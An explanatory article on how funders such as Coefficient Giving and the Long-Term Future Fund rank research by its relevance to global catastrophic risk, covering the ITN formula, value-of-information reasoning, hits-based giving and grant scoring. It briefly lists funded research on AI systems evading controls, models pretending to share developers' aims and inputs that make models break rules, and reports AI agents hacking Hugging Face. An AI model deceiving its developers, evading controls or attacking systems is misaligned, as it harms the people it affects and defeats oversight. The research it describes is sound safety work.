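# Prioritising research by its relevance to global catastrophic risk: how funders and review panels decide

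## What it means for research to matter to catastrophic risk

Private foundations, government agencies and review services put money and expert time into research that might lower the chance of very large disasters, such as an extreme pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI. They cannot fund or read everything, so they rank research partly by its relevance, meaning how much it could improve decisions that affect catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure relevance directly when the choice is made, and for the largest risks nobody can measure it much later either. Reviewers therefore use criteria, scores, forecasts and rough models, most of which draw on the same few ideas about risk, information and the effect of an extra dollar.

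### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of an event that does serious harm on a worldwide scale. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) exclude an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, but include an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, even if some part of the world escapes. They deliberately left the range in between vague. Catastrophes above the higher figure have happened many times, and their examples include the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

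An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but few global catastrophes would be existential. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that defining existential risk only as extinction risk would be too narrow. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Humanity would survive in either case, but the loss could be similar in size to the loss from extinction.

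How much worse an existential catastrophe would be than other global catastrophes depends on how much weight people who do not yet exist should get, which ethicists dispute. If the goodness of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss. Greaves notes that "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to its effects on particular people, have less clear implications. Two reviewers can therefore agree on every fact in a grant proposal about how survivors of a nuclear war might restart industry and still differ greatly on how much it matters, because only one of them counts the welfare of people born in the centuries after the recovery.

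### Relevance and quality

A study's quality is how sound its design, data and reasoning are, and it varies independently of the study's relevance. A badly designed survey about pandemic preparedness could still matter to catastrophic risk by shaping a national budget, whereas a flawless trial of a hair loss treatment has no bearing on it.

An important subject is also not enough to make a study relevant. In *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) make this point about medicine, where some funders set priorities by the burden of each disease. The burden can help identify a neglected area, but not which study to do there. For a cancer screening programme, the most useful study might be one that measures how often the test misses a tumour, if making a good decision depends on that number. They define a study's value as the extent to which it reduces uncertainty and so prevents errors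 by decision-makers.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research papers, offers a similar candidate definition in *What is global-priorities-relevant research?* It defines the direct impact of research as the value of its information in helping governments, funders and others make better decisions. This excludes truth for its own sake and basic research that is useful mainly for other research. Excluding basic research is awkward because a method or measurement may change no decision itself but make many later studies possible. The Unjournal has not officially adopted the definition and does give some credit for such work.

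### The value of an extra dollar

Before asking about a particular study, a funder can ask which problem deserves more money. The usual tool has three criteria: importance (the size of the problem), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how far more money would help). Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of the funder Coefficient Giving, which still uses it to choose causes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it an exact form in late 2014, which the EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out:

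value per extra dollar = (value per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per dollar. In each of two hypothetical problems, 1% more resources would solve another 0.1% of the problem.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value per 1% solved | 1,000 units | 200 units |
| Current spending | $10 million | $1 million |
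| Increase from an extra $100,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Share of the problem that this solves | 0.1% | 1% |
| Value of the extra $100,000 | 100 units | 200 units |

Although problem A is five times as important, the extra money does twice as much good in B because it is ten times as large relative to B's existing budget. This advantage shrinks as B's budget grows. At $2 million, another $100,000 adds only 5% to the budget, solves 0.5% of the problem and yields the same 100 units as in A. Returns diminish in this way when early funders take the best opportunities and later ones take what is left. The formula suits problems with diminishing returns but can mislead about problems where returns rise with scale.

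It also suggests a precision that the inputs rarely justify. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points mean a factor of ten. The organisation's staff are reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. By that rule, the gap of about 0.6 points between A and B is too small to rank one above the other with confidence.

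The boundaries of the problem cause even more trouble. Suppose B's $1 million counts only the groups that use B's name, while others spend $4 million on the same problem under different labels. The extra $100,000 is then a 2% increase and yields 40 units, so A wins. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay by the forum writer Lizka on such back-of-the-envelope calculations, lists this mismatch among several common errors. Another is what she calls the cause-stuffing pump. It relies on a rule of thumb from *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, which holds that if each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem, tractability seldom differs by more than a factor of 100 between problems. Suppose we plan to vaccinate 100 people, then redefine the problem to include 100,000 more in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance rises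 about a thousandfold, but the rule of thumb lets tractability fall by a hundredfold at most, so the plan looks ten times better although the money would go to the same 100 people. This mistake is easier to make with speculative risks that have unclear boundaries than with malaria. Lizka trusts the method most for narrow problems of a similar kind.

### The step that research adds

Funding research is less certain to do good than funding bed nets, because a study may not produce a result. A result does good only if it changes a decision and the new decision is better than the one it replaced.

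Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, draws this as a decision tree for catastrophic risk. A decision-maker first chooses whether to pay for research into how high a risk is and then, with or without the results, whether to pay to reduce it.

Some invented numbers show how the tree works. The risk is equally likely to be high or low. A protective measure costs 40 units, averts 100 units of harm if the risk is high, and averts nothing if it is low. Without research, buying the measure has an expected value of 50 − 40 = 10 units, which is better than doing nothing. With a perfect answer, the decision-maker buys only when the risk is high, and the expected value is 0.5 × 60 = 30 units. The perfect answer is therefore worth 20 units. If the measure cost 5 units, the same answer would be worth only 2.5, because buying would be an easy choice without it. Barrett says research is generally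 worth most where it has a substantial chance of informing the choice. Learning that the risk is low can be useful because it frees the 40 units for something else.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right 90% of the time, whether the risk is high or low, and the decision-maker follows it. The gain drops from 20 units to 15. At 60% accuracy the gain is zero. At 50% the decision-maker is 5 units worse off than without the study, having skipped protection against some high risks and bought it against some low ones. A decision-maker who knew how unreliable the study was would ignore it and lose only what it cost, so the harm comes from trusting a result more than its accuracy justifies.

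The other two conditions reduce the figure further. If the 90% study has an even chance of producing any result, and officials would act on that result one time in five, its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 15 = 1.5 units. A funder should compare that gain with the cost of the study, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule for health research. If officials were more likely to act on the results, the expected gain from the 90% study would rise, but so would the expected loss from the 50% study.

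Findings that a disaster is very unlikely need special care. Bostrom (2013) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the chance of a hidden flaw in an analysis can easily exceed the tiny probability it reports. Suppose a study puts the probability of an accident at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the study contains a serious error, and one chance in a thousand of the accident if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure.

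For most catastrophic risks, nobody has reliable numbers to enter in the decision tree. Crater records and sky surveys constrain the probability of an asteroid impact fairly well, but Bostrom and Cirkovic see no rigorous way to assign a probability to a serious bioterrorist attack within a decade. They still call it "misplaced scientism" to attend only to the risks that allow hard methods, since that would mean ignoring many of the largest. That seems right, but it means the decision tree often exposes a disagreement about the inputs and much less often settles it.

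### With the grant and without it

The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the same project, the grant's counterfactual impact is whatever the other funder does with the money it saved.

If researchers don't find an answer now, they will usually find it later. Cotton-Barratt therefore models the effect of an extra dollar as bringing the solution forward by a small amount of time. The simplest version of his model divides the annual benefit of a solution by annual spending, multiplies by the chance of eventual success, and divides by the natural logarithm of how many times today's total research that success might require. His example is nuclear fusion, with a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total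 research reaches 100 times today's level, which gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. The amount of research required is the least certain input, but it also affects the result least because the model uses its logarithm. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 times today's level lowers the benefit only to about $14 per dollar.

The model assumes that other funders do not react. In practice, they may enter a field because of a grant, or decide that the field no longer needs their money. The model also treats each year of delay as equally harmful, which suits fusion research better than research on catastrophic risk. Having a vaccine method a year earlier matters a great deal if a pandemic arrives within that year, while findings about a technology's safety may matter little once governments have committed to a policy.

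Funders ask applicants for a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a project is supposed to produce its benefit. A team might propose to measure how well cheap air filters remove viruses, expecting that engineers will write the results into a standard, regulators will adopt it, and fewer people will catch the next pandemic disease at work. Writing the steps down lets a reviewer question each one separately and see how quickly the odds shrink. If each of four steps has an even chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the whole chain has about a 6% chance.

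A funder's average grant can be worth much more than its marginal grant, the one it would make only if it had a little more money. Suppose a funder has $2 million and three $1 million proposals, worth 50, 20 and 5 units. It will pay for the first two, so its grants average 35 units, but its marginal grant is worth only 5. A donor considering giving this funder another million should look at the value of the marginal grant, not the average.

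### Why the usual feedback is missing

A funder of work on catastrophic risk mostly cannot check whether that work prevents catastrophes and adjust its funding accordingly, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen or the reason it did not. By contrast, a charity that hands out bed nets can compare malaria deaths in places with and without them, and change its approach if the nets fail.

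It is hard to judge from outcomes whether a programme has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a programme, if it works, halves the yearly chance of some catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance of twenty years without that catastrophe is 98% if the programme works and 96% if it does nothing. Someone who initially gave the programme a 50% chance of working would, after twenty such years, raise that estimate only to 50.5%. Even a catastrophe during those years would lower it only to about one in three, because half the risk remains when the programme works.

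Funders have no record of existential disasters to learn from. Bostrom (2006) remarks in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* that humanity is still here, so no such disaster has ever occurred. After the first, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, accepts that grants against catastrophic risk allow little learning and adjustment, but argues that their enormous potential upside can more than make up for it. That may be true, but the size of the upside is itself an estimate, and funders lack the feedback that would test it.

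Funders can observe the earlier links in a theory of change, such as whether the team finished the study, whether other researchers reproduced the result, and whether an agency changed a rule afterwards. These checks are worth making because they can reveal that a project has failed. They are weaker evidence of success, because a rule change shows only that a study had influence, which a wrong result can also have.

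## Coefficient Giving: first the cause, then the grant

Coefficient Giving advises wealthy donors and directs their grants, and it funds more work on AI safety than anyone else. It began in 2011 as a partnership between GiveWell, which searches for charities with strong evidence that they save or improve lives cheaply, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says the new name better suits an adviser to many donors, although Good Ventures is still its main donor.

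Coefficient Giving makes much of its judgement about relevance before anyone reads a proposal. For catastrophic risk, it has one team for AI and another for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the organisation's total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, more than 50% up on the year before, including global health, farm animal welfare and housing policy. In spring 2026 the AI staff expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures that year, plus money from dozens of other donors.

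### Choosing the cause

Berger argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the choice of cause is a philanthropist's most important decision, because it largely determines whom the funder hires and which organisations it notices. Coefficient Giving has come to give less weight to tractability, one of the three criteria it uses to compare causes, because political opportunities open and close without warning and causes that staff had thought intractable made progress. Neglectedness is easier to see. For example, Strep A, a bacterial disease, kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but gets about a hundredth as much money for vaccine research. In 2015 very few people were thinking deeply about the risks of advanced AI, so the organisation funded research centres and training programmes while still unsure how much they would achieve.

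The leadership divides the money according to how much weight it gives each moral outlook, and uses shared units only within each part. Berger explains that with a single unit for all causes, almost any exchange rate between animal suffering, human lives and the survival of humanity would send the whole budget to one of them. A proposal about overseeing AI systems therefore competes with other AI proposals and not with malaria programmes. Reviewers of single grants avoid a comparison they could hardly make, but they also have little occasion to question the largest judgement about relevance, which the leadership has already made.

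### Investigating one grant

Once a cause has a budget, its staff look for gaps. Abbey Chaver, who handles grants on the security of AI systems, explains in Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) that the first job was to list the lines of research that seemed most necessary, estimate how many people worked on each, and find the largest shortfall. The technical AI safety team does similar work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a notice for trainees seeking a placement with that team, lists tasks such as assessing possible projects on the three criteria, interviewing outside experts and drafting part of a future call for proposals.

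Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes what usually happens next. A staff member, the investigator, finds a promising person or organisation and has a first conversation with them. The investigator then sends a short write-up to a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether a full investigation is worthwhile. That investigation normally takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though a complex or multi-year grant takes four to six months. The investigator asks about the planned work, the case for its impact and the likely obstacles. The investigator also asks what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes, which helps to show what an extra dollar would achieve.

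The investigator next writes up the full case for the manager and senior leadership, and together they often reach a decision within two weeks. Legally, they only recommend the grant, and Good Ventures or another partner pays it after its own checks. In practice, over 99.5% of grants that reached this stage have been paid, and most of the rest fell through because the applicant asked to cancel or postpone.

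A grant can be approved without the leaders agreeing on its merits. Under an older rule at Open Philanthropy, a programme officer had to persuade Karnofsky and Tuna of the merits of at least half the portfolio. Up to 40% could go to grants that the two might support if they knew more, and up to 10% to grants that met neither test, which received a much shorter check. The rule protected unusual ideas from a veto by people who knew less about the field, but it relied more heavily on one officer's judgement. Some senior staff still have a small discretionary pool.

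Investigators spend much of their time deciding what they still need to know. Trevor Levin, who works on US AI policy, tries to ask early which piece of evidence would be most likely to change the decision. If a proposal looks weak but lies in an unfamiliar field, that evidence may come from a fifteen-minute call with the right expert. If a project's leader seems overstretched, it may come from a conversation about how deeply the leader has thought through the details. This applies the previous section's value-of-information reasoning to the funder's own working hours.

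Two biosecurity grants show how much the effort of investigating a grant varies. Chris Bakerlee asked a contact at another organisation about interesting people at a recent event, and heard of a master's graduate in Europe with useful expertise. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended several months of full support so that the graduate could leave a job and move into biosecurity. The other grant began with a proposal from ERA, which runs research fellowships, for a programme combining AI and biology. Bakerlee spent just under two months testing ERA's assumptions, asking colleagues about its track record, considering how the programme might do harm, and suggesting changes to its structure. Both grants depended heavily on assessing people, because the team had already concluded that biosecurity needed more people.

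The people who give these references often know the applicants. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its investigators often have close ties to the funders and grantees in their fields, and requires each investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might create a conflict of interest. Most grantees don't have to submit a formal written report after they are paid. The investigator usually checks on progress every six months or so, and investigates again if the grant comes up for renewal.

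### Relevance fixed by a list

With a call for proposals, the funder judges relevance even earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research listed 21 areas in five groups, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where applicants would face a high bar.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether AI systems could evade the controls on them |
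| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal signals to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Finding entirely new ways to align superintelligent systems |

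The staff would consider proposals outside the list but gave them lower priority. They could also ask an applicant to connect a project to one of two concerns. The first was that AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflict with their developers' goals. The second was that methods for controlling such agents might fail once systems become far more capable.

A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), gave eligibility conditions, desirable features and sample projects for individual areas. One favoured area was the search for inputs that make a language model break its developers' rules. To qualify, a project had to look for cases where the model competently pursues a forbidden goal. Studies of cases where the model merely misunderstands or makes things up were ineligible, however good, because the staff expected developers to remove such errors anyway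 as they made models more capable. The staff made this judgement about counterfactual impact before the first application arrived.

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Applicants who were invited to continue then sent a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline and a budget. Small grants would probably need only the proposal and a short video call, while larger ones required more discussion. Staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The organisation expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

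With a list like this, reviewers don't have to argue about the value of a whole field each time a proposal arrives, and newcomers can see which areas to work on. It also makes mistakes harder to notice, because leaving out an important area discourages everyone who works on it, and reviewers may never see what they missed. Misjudging a single proposal loses only one project. Open Philanthropy admitted that its choices were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not claim that they were objectively the most important areas.

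The funder described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. Because the call records only a plan, judging its list would require data on the applications and grants in each area, and a later measure of whether the favoured areas produced more useful findings than the others.

A separate call relied less on technical conditions and more on general criteria. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered six subjects, among them policy development, law and the practices of AI companies. Its staff looked at six things:

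- whether the project has a plausible theory of change
- the applicant's track record
- the applicant's judgement under uncertainty
- awareness of what could go wrong
- whether the budget is reasonable
- whether the size suits the funder, which usually starts with $200,000 to $2 million a year

The first three mattered most at the opening stage. Staff weighed all six "holistically" and published no points or weights. For research, they suggested asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy, which is a good test of relevance.

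The governance call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving was pleased with the resulting grants, but wanted more of its staff to look for critical gaps themselves instead of sorting applications. By that spring, the biosecurity team was running its first major call.

### Hits-based giving

The organisation is willing to make grants that will probably fail. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky called this hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes account for much of the good a funder does and make up for many failures. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he would consider them equally promising. His historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped to start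 the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for early work on the contraceptive pill.

Karnofsky concluded that a funder seeking hits should not insist on strong evidence, a high probability of success or the agreement of most experts. Good evidence usually takes sustained effort and money to produce, so a cause with plenty of evidence is probably not neglected. He would still worry if no expert agreed with him. Instead of these requirements, he proposed applying the three criteria, considering the best and worst plausible outcomes, and relying on people who know a field deeply.

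He admitted that these people might be friends of the applicants, and that a close circle might reinforce its own errors. His remedies were disclosure, a deliberate search for opposing views, and advice from staff without such ties. But he thought that if the funder excluded well-informed friends, it would miss some of its best opportunities.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 10% estimate. If the real chance of success is 2%, the risky grant prevents only 100 deaths on average, a fifth as many as the safe one. A funder would be slow to discover this error from experience. Ten failures in a row have a 35% chance of occurring if the estimate is right and an 82% chance if the true figure is 2%, so they would tell the funder little. Only after about thirty failures, which have a 4% chance in the first case and a 55% chance in the second, would the funder have strong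 reason to doubt the estimate, and by then it would have spent $30 million. This also assumes that the funder can recognise a success, which is easier with a contraceptive pill than with a prevented catastrophe.

Failed grants may also do harm by speeding up the danger the funder wants to reduce. Some critics regard the organisation's early grant to OpenAI as a serious mistake. If failures do harm, successful grants have to make up for that harm as well as the wasted money.

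Some of Coefficient Giving's grants may be hits. One candidate is MATS, the training programme mentioned above, which was a student side project when it received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Its first group had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time. Over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. That percentage overstates the funding's effect, because a programme that accepts only 4–7% of its applicants presumably picks many people who would have entered the field anyway.

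*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) gives another possible example of what the grants achieved. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two main outside groups, including Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that Coefficient Giving had helped to start. The grants evidently built expertise that was needed in an emergency, which is more than most funders of speculative research can show, though it does not amount to a measured fall in risk.

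A list of successes cannot give the success rate, because it leaves out the failures. The EA Forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find the rate and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

### How accurate the staff's predictions were

Investigators can at least test their judgement on nearer events. The internal write-up for a grant has an optional section for predictions, such as a 70% chance that a group will have staff in two more European countries by a given date, or an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed the 2,850 predictions staff had made by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

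Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. By this standard, the staff did reasonably well overall. Events they gave a 10% chance or less happened 12% of the time, against an average forecast of 6%. The staff seemed seriously overconfident about events they thought more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time. That group contained just eight predictions, while every other group had at least 40, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

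Someone who answers 50% to every question may be perfectly calibrated but tell a funder nothing, so Prieto also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The staff averaged 0.217, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score by giving the more likely answer a 68% chance every time. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, although they answered different questions.

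The staff knew roughly how uncertain they were but were not very good at telling which grants would reach their milestones. One explanation is that they spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. Prieto was unsure whether better forecasts would be worth the time. Only 13% of the predictions had horizons of four years or more. Longer-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones, possibly because staff avoided the hardest long-range questions.

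The results may also overstate the staff's accuracy. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and about 45% of the predictions that had come due had no true-or-false score. The database covered only approved grants, so it cannot show whether the rejected ones would have done better. Most of the questions were also not about relevance, so an investigator could forecast a grantee's hiring perfectly and still have picked a line of research that makes no difference to catastrophic risk.

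### Who makes the judgement

If so little can be learned from outcomes, the backgrounds of the people who decide matter more. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe examined those backgrounds at five large AI safety funders, including Coefficient Giving. He had led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that closed after several of these funders turned it down. Using LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, he found one grantmaker with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with slight political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with slight experience as 15% of one, which gave the equivalent of 5 advocacy experts, compared with 19 people with a background in academic-style research. He found essentially nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

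Green-Lowe thinks this explains why funders prefer research to lobbying and trust personal impressions. In its rejection letter to his group, Open Philanthropy mentioned insufficient counterfactual impact and doubts about the group's political aptitude, but gave no score or benchmark. He wants funders to publish their criteria, give points for each, and explain in writing whenever they overrule the total.

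Defenders reply that the relevant teams have only about ten people, that each hire must meet many requirements, and that the staff already consult people with long policy experience. Green-Lowe answers that many of these advisers write policy papers but have never run a campaign or persuaded a legislator. Coefficient Giving has since announced that it appointed Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to oversee its work on US AI policy.

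The exact ratio deserves little weight. It falls from almost four to one to about two to one if all five borderline cases count fully as advocacy experts, and the person who did the counting had a grievance against the funders. Even the higher figure would show only that the grantmakers have similar backgrounds. The complaint about missing scores is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's career. A funder that records its reasons in a fixed form can later check which of them predicted good grants. One grantmaker objected that applicants would try to raise their scores, for instance by holding many useless meetings with junior congressional staff. That is a real danger, but a funder could respond by keeping some criteria private or allowing exceptions, and still write scores down.

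Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the concentration of money itself. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the study of existential risk is dominated by one school of thought, which ties the subject to a hopeful vision of humanity's technological future and to moral views that most people do not share. When a few funders sympathise with that school, researchers have a reason to study its questions and avoid criticising it. Cremer and Kemp reported that colleagues had warned them against publishing, mainly for fear of losing money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. They did not know whether the fear was justified, but thought it could silence critics either way. They want a more diverse field and more democratic ways of deciding what to do about the risks.

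One possible reply, from Karnofsky's essay, is that a funder who waits for wide agreement will miss neglected problems, such as AI risk in 2015. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving also expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, and offered to show proposals to more than 20 other donors. These donors help if they choose differently from Coefficient Giving. For example, Good Ventures has indicated that it is not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, and the staff recommend such work to others. But if the other donors mostly follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, the field gains money but few independent opinions about what is relevant. The 21 areas had the same weakness, since they reflected what one group of evaluators already knew.

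### The shortage of grantmakers

By 2026 the organisation's AI staff were arguing that good grants depended less on money than on people to find and investigate them. A grantmaker who had just left roughly estimated that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million. Coefficient Giving expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Its staff warned that if it hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

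A temporary grantmaker for another fund asked why anyone needed more staff when he could immediately name five respected organisations that might each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that some organisations want other donors to avoid depending on one, some are waiting for an investigator, and others received a grant too recently for the staff to look at them again. Some could also do good with more money, but less per dollar than the funder requires.

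Only the reasons that concern waiting support the claim of a staff shortage. If an organisation's next project falls below the funding threshold, another investigator would only confirm the rejection. The former grantmaker recalled proposals that seemed good enough but were turned down or left in the queue because the team lacked time. The closure of the governance call also suggests a shortage. Still, most of this evidence comes from people who were trying to recruit grantmakers, and nobody has published a count of worthwhile proposals that lapsed.

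If the shortage of staff time is real, it changes which grants look best. Suppose two grants cost the same, but one is worth 100 units and takes 10 hours to investigate, while the other is worth 150 units and takes 50 hours. A funder short of money should prefer the second, but a funder short of time should prefer the first, which yields 10 units per hour rather than 3. A shortage of time therefore favours renewals, familiar applicants and topics on an existing list, which conflicts with Coefficient Giving's hope of finding neglected ideas. The organisation has nevertheless moved towards designing new projects and recruiting founders for them, although this takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Its staff evidently believe that the most valuable projects are ones nobody has proposed to them.

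## The Long-Term Future Fund: scores and a funding threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, gave every application a numerical score. Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder, publishes no points or weights for its decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund was part of EA Funds, which pools donations at a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and has specialists choose the grants. The fund supported early-stage work to reduce catastrophic risk, much of it by individuals. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants by the fund since 2017, worth just under $35 million.

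In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and approved 263 (30%), granting about $9.1 million in total, or $34,600 on average. Nearly all the managers worked part-time. Someone answering questions alongside Zhang (2023) in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* estimated the managers' combined effort at about 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, that allows roughly three hours per application, so the managers needed a way to make many small decisions quickly.

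### How the scores worked

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes how the fund decided on applications. Each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the mean score was above the funding threshold.

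Suppose three managers give a proposal +4, +2 and +1. The mean is 2.33, so the proposal passes if the threshold is 2.0 and fails if it is 2.5. The result also depends on which managers score it. If the third manager gives no score, the mean is 3.0 and the proposal passes at either threshold. One manager told Zhang's readers that two or three people usually scored an application, and more if it was large or close to the threshold. Another said that a single manager was assessing the vast majority of applications, and that the fund's chair then did a quick check.

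In principle, a score of zero meant that making the grant would be like burning the money, and a negative score meant that the project would do harm on average. In practice, managers used this part of the scale differently. When one manager weakly suspected that a project was slightly harmful, they usually gave it a low positive score so that more confident colleagues could outvote the doubt. Another gave a negative score and offered to change or delete it. If two colleagues had scored a proposal +4 and +3, a third score of +1 would bring the mean to 2.67, while a score of −1 would bring it to 2.0. With a threshold of 2.5, the proposal would be funded in the first case and rejected in the second, even if both scores expressed the same mild doubt.

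The managers acknowledged that their scores were precise only near the threshold. They were trying to judge whether a proposal deserved funding, so they saw little reason to refine a score when the answer was clear. A +4 therefore does not mean twice as much good per dollar as a +2. Rough scores are harmless when one person decides, but they can change an average. In the first example, the most enthusiastic manager might as easily have written +5 as +4, which would have raised the mean from 2.33 to 2.67 and put the proposal above 2.5.

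Few of the scores came from explicit estimates of cost-effectiveness. In a discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one manager guessed that colleagues made such estimates for 5–20% of grants. Another had made them for whole classes of grant, such as independent research, and then applied rough rules to each case. A third kept in mind a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If that grant would cost $30,000 and an applicant wanted $90,000, the manager would ask whether the new project was better than three breakeven grants. This method compares a proposal with other uses of the money and doesn't require an estimate of how much either would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

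Averaging also favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Scores of +3, +3 and +3 pass at any threshold the fund used, whereas +5, +1 and +1 average only 2.33. Managers did disagree in this way, with some excited by a research project that others considered useless for preventing catastrophe. A funder seeking rare large successes might want to back the project with one strong champion, as Open Philanthropy's older rule allowed for part of its portfolio. Averaging guards against a mistaken champion, but it works badly when the champion is the only manager who understands the field.

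### A threshold that followed donations

The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. Money for this kind of work had become scarcer after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. Applications also rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund calculated that the first increase would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022, assuming the scores had kept the same meaning. By July 2023 it had about $1 million in reserve, roughly a month's spending, and had put on hold the lowest-scoring 40% (approximately) of the grants that passed the threshold.

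To show donors what more money would buy, Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by mean score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Linchuan Zhang, a fellow manager, then picked applications at random from each budget level and combined them into fictional but representative grants.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | A grant that the extra money might fund |
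| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways in which AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
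| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to change field after an earlier grant brought no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers do not think particularly impactful ($2,000) |

All five examples concern AI safety, so their ranking depends little on the general subject and much more on the applicant's record and the managers' opinion of the particular project. Subject mattered most when the budget was smallest. With only $100,000, some managers would have funded no biosecurity work.

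The Long-Term Future Fund told readers to give elsewhere if they thought another organisation's marginal grant was better. One reader suggested improving how the two managers chose their example applications. The managers had picked them without regard to size, so the examples could over-represent small grants, while most of a donor's money would go to large ones.

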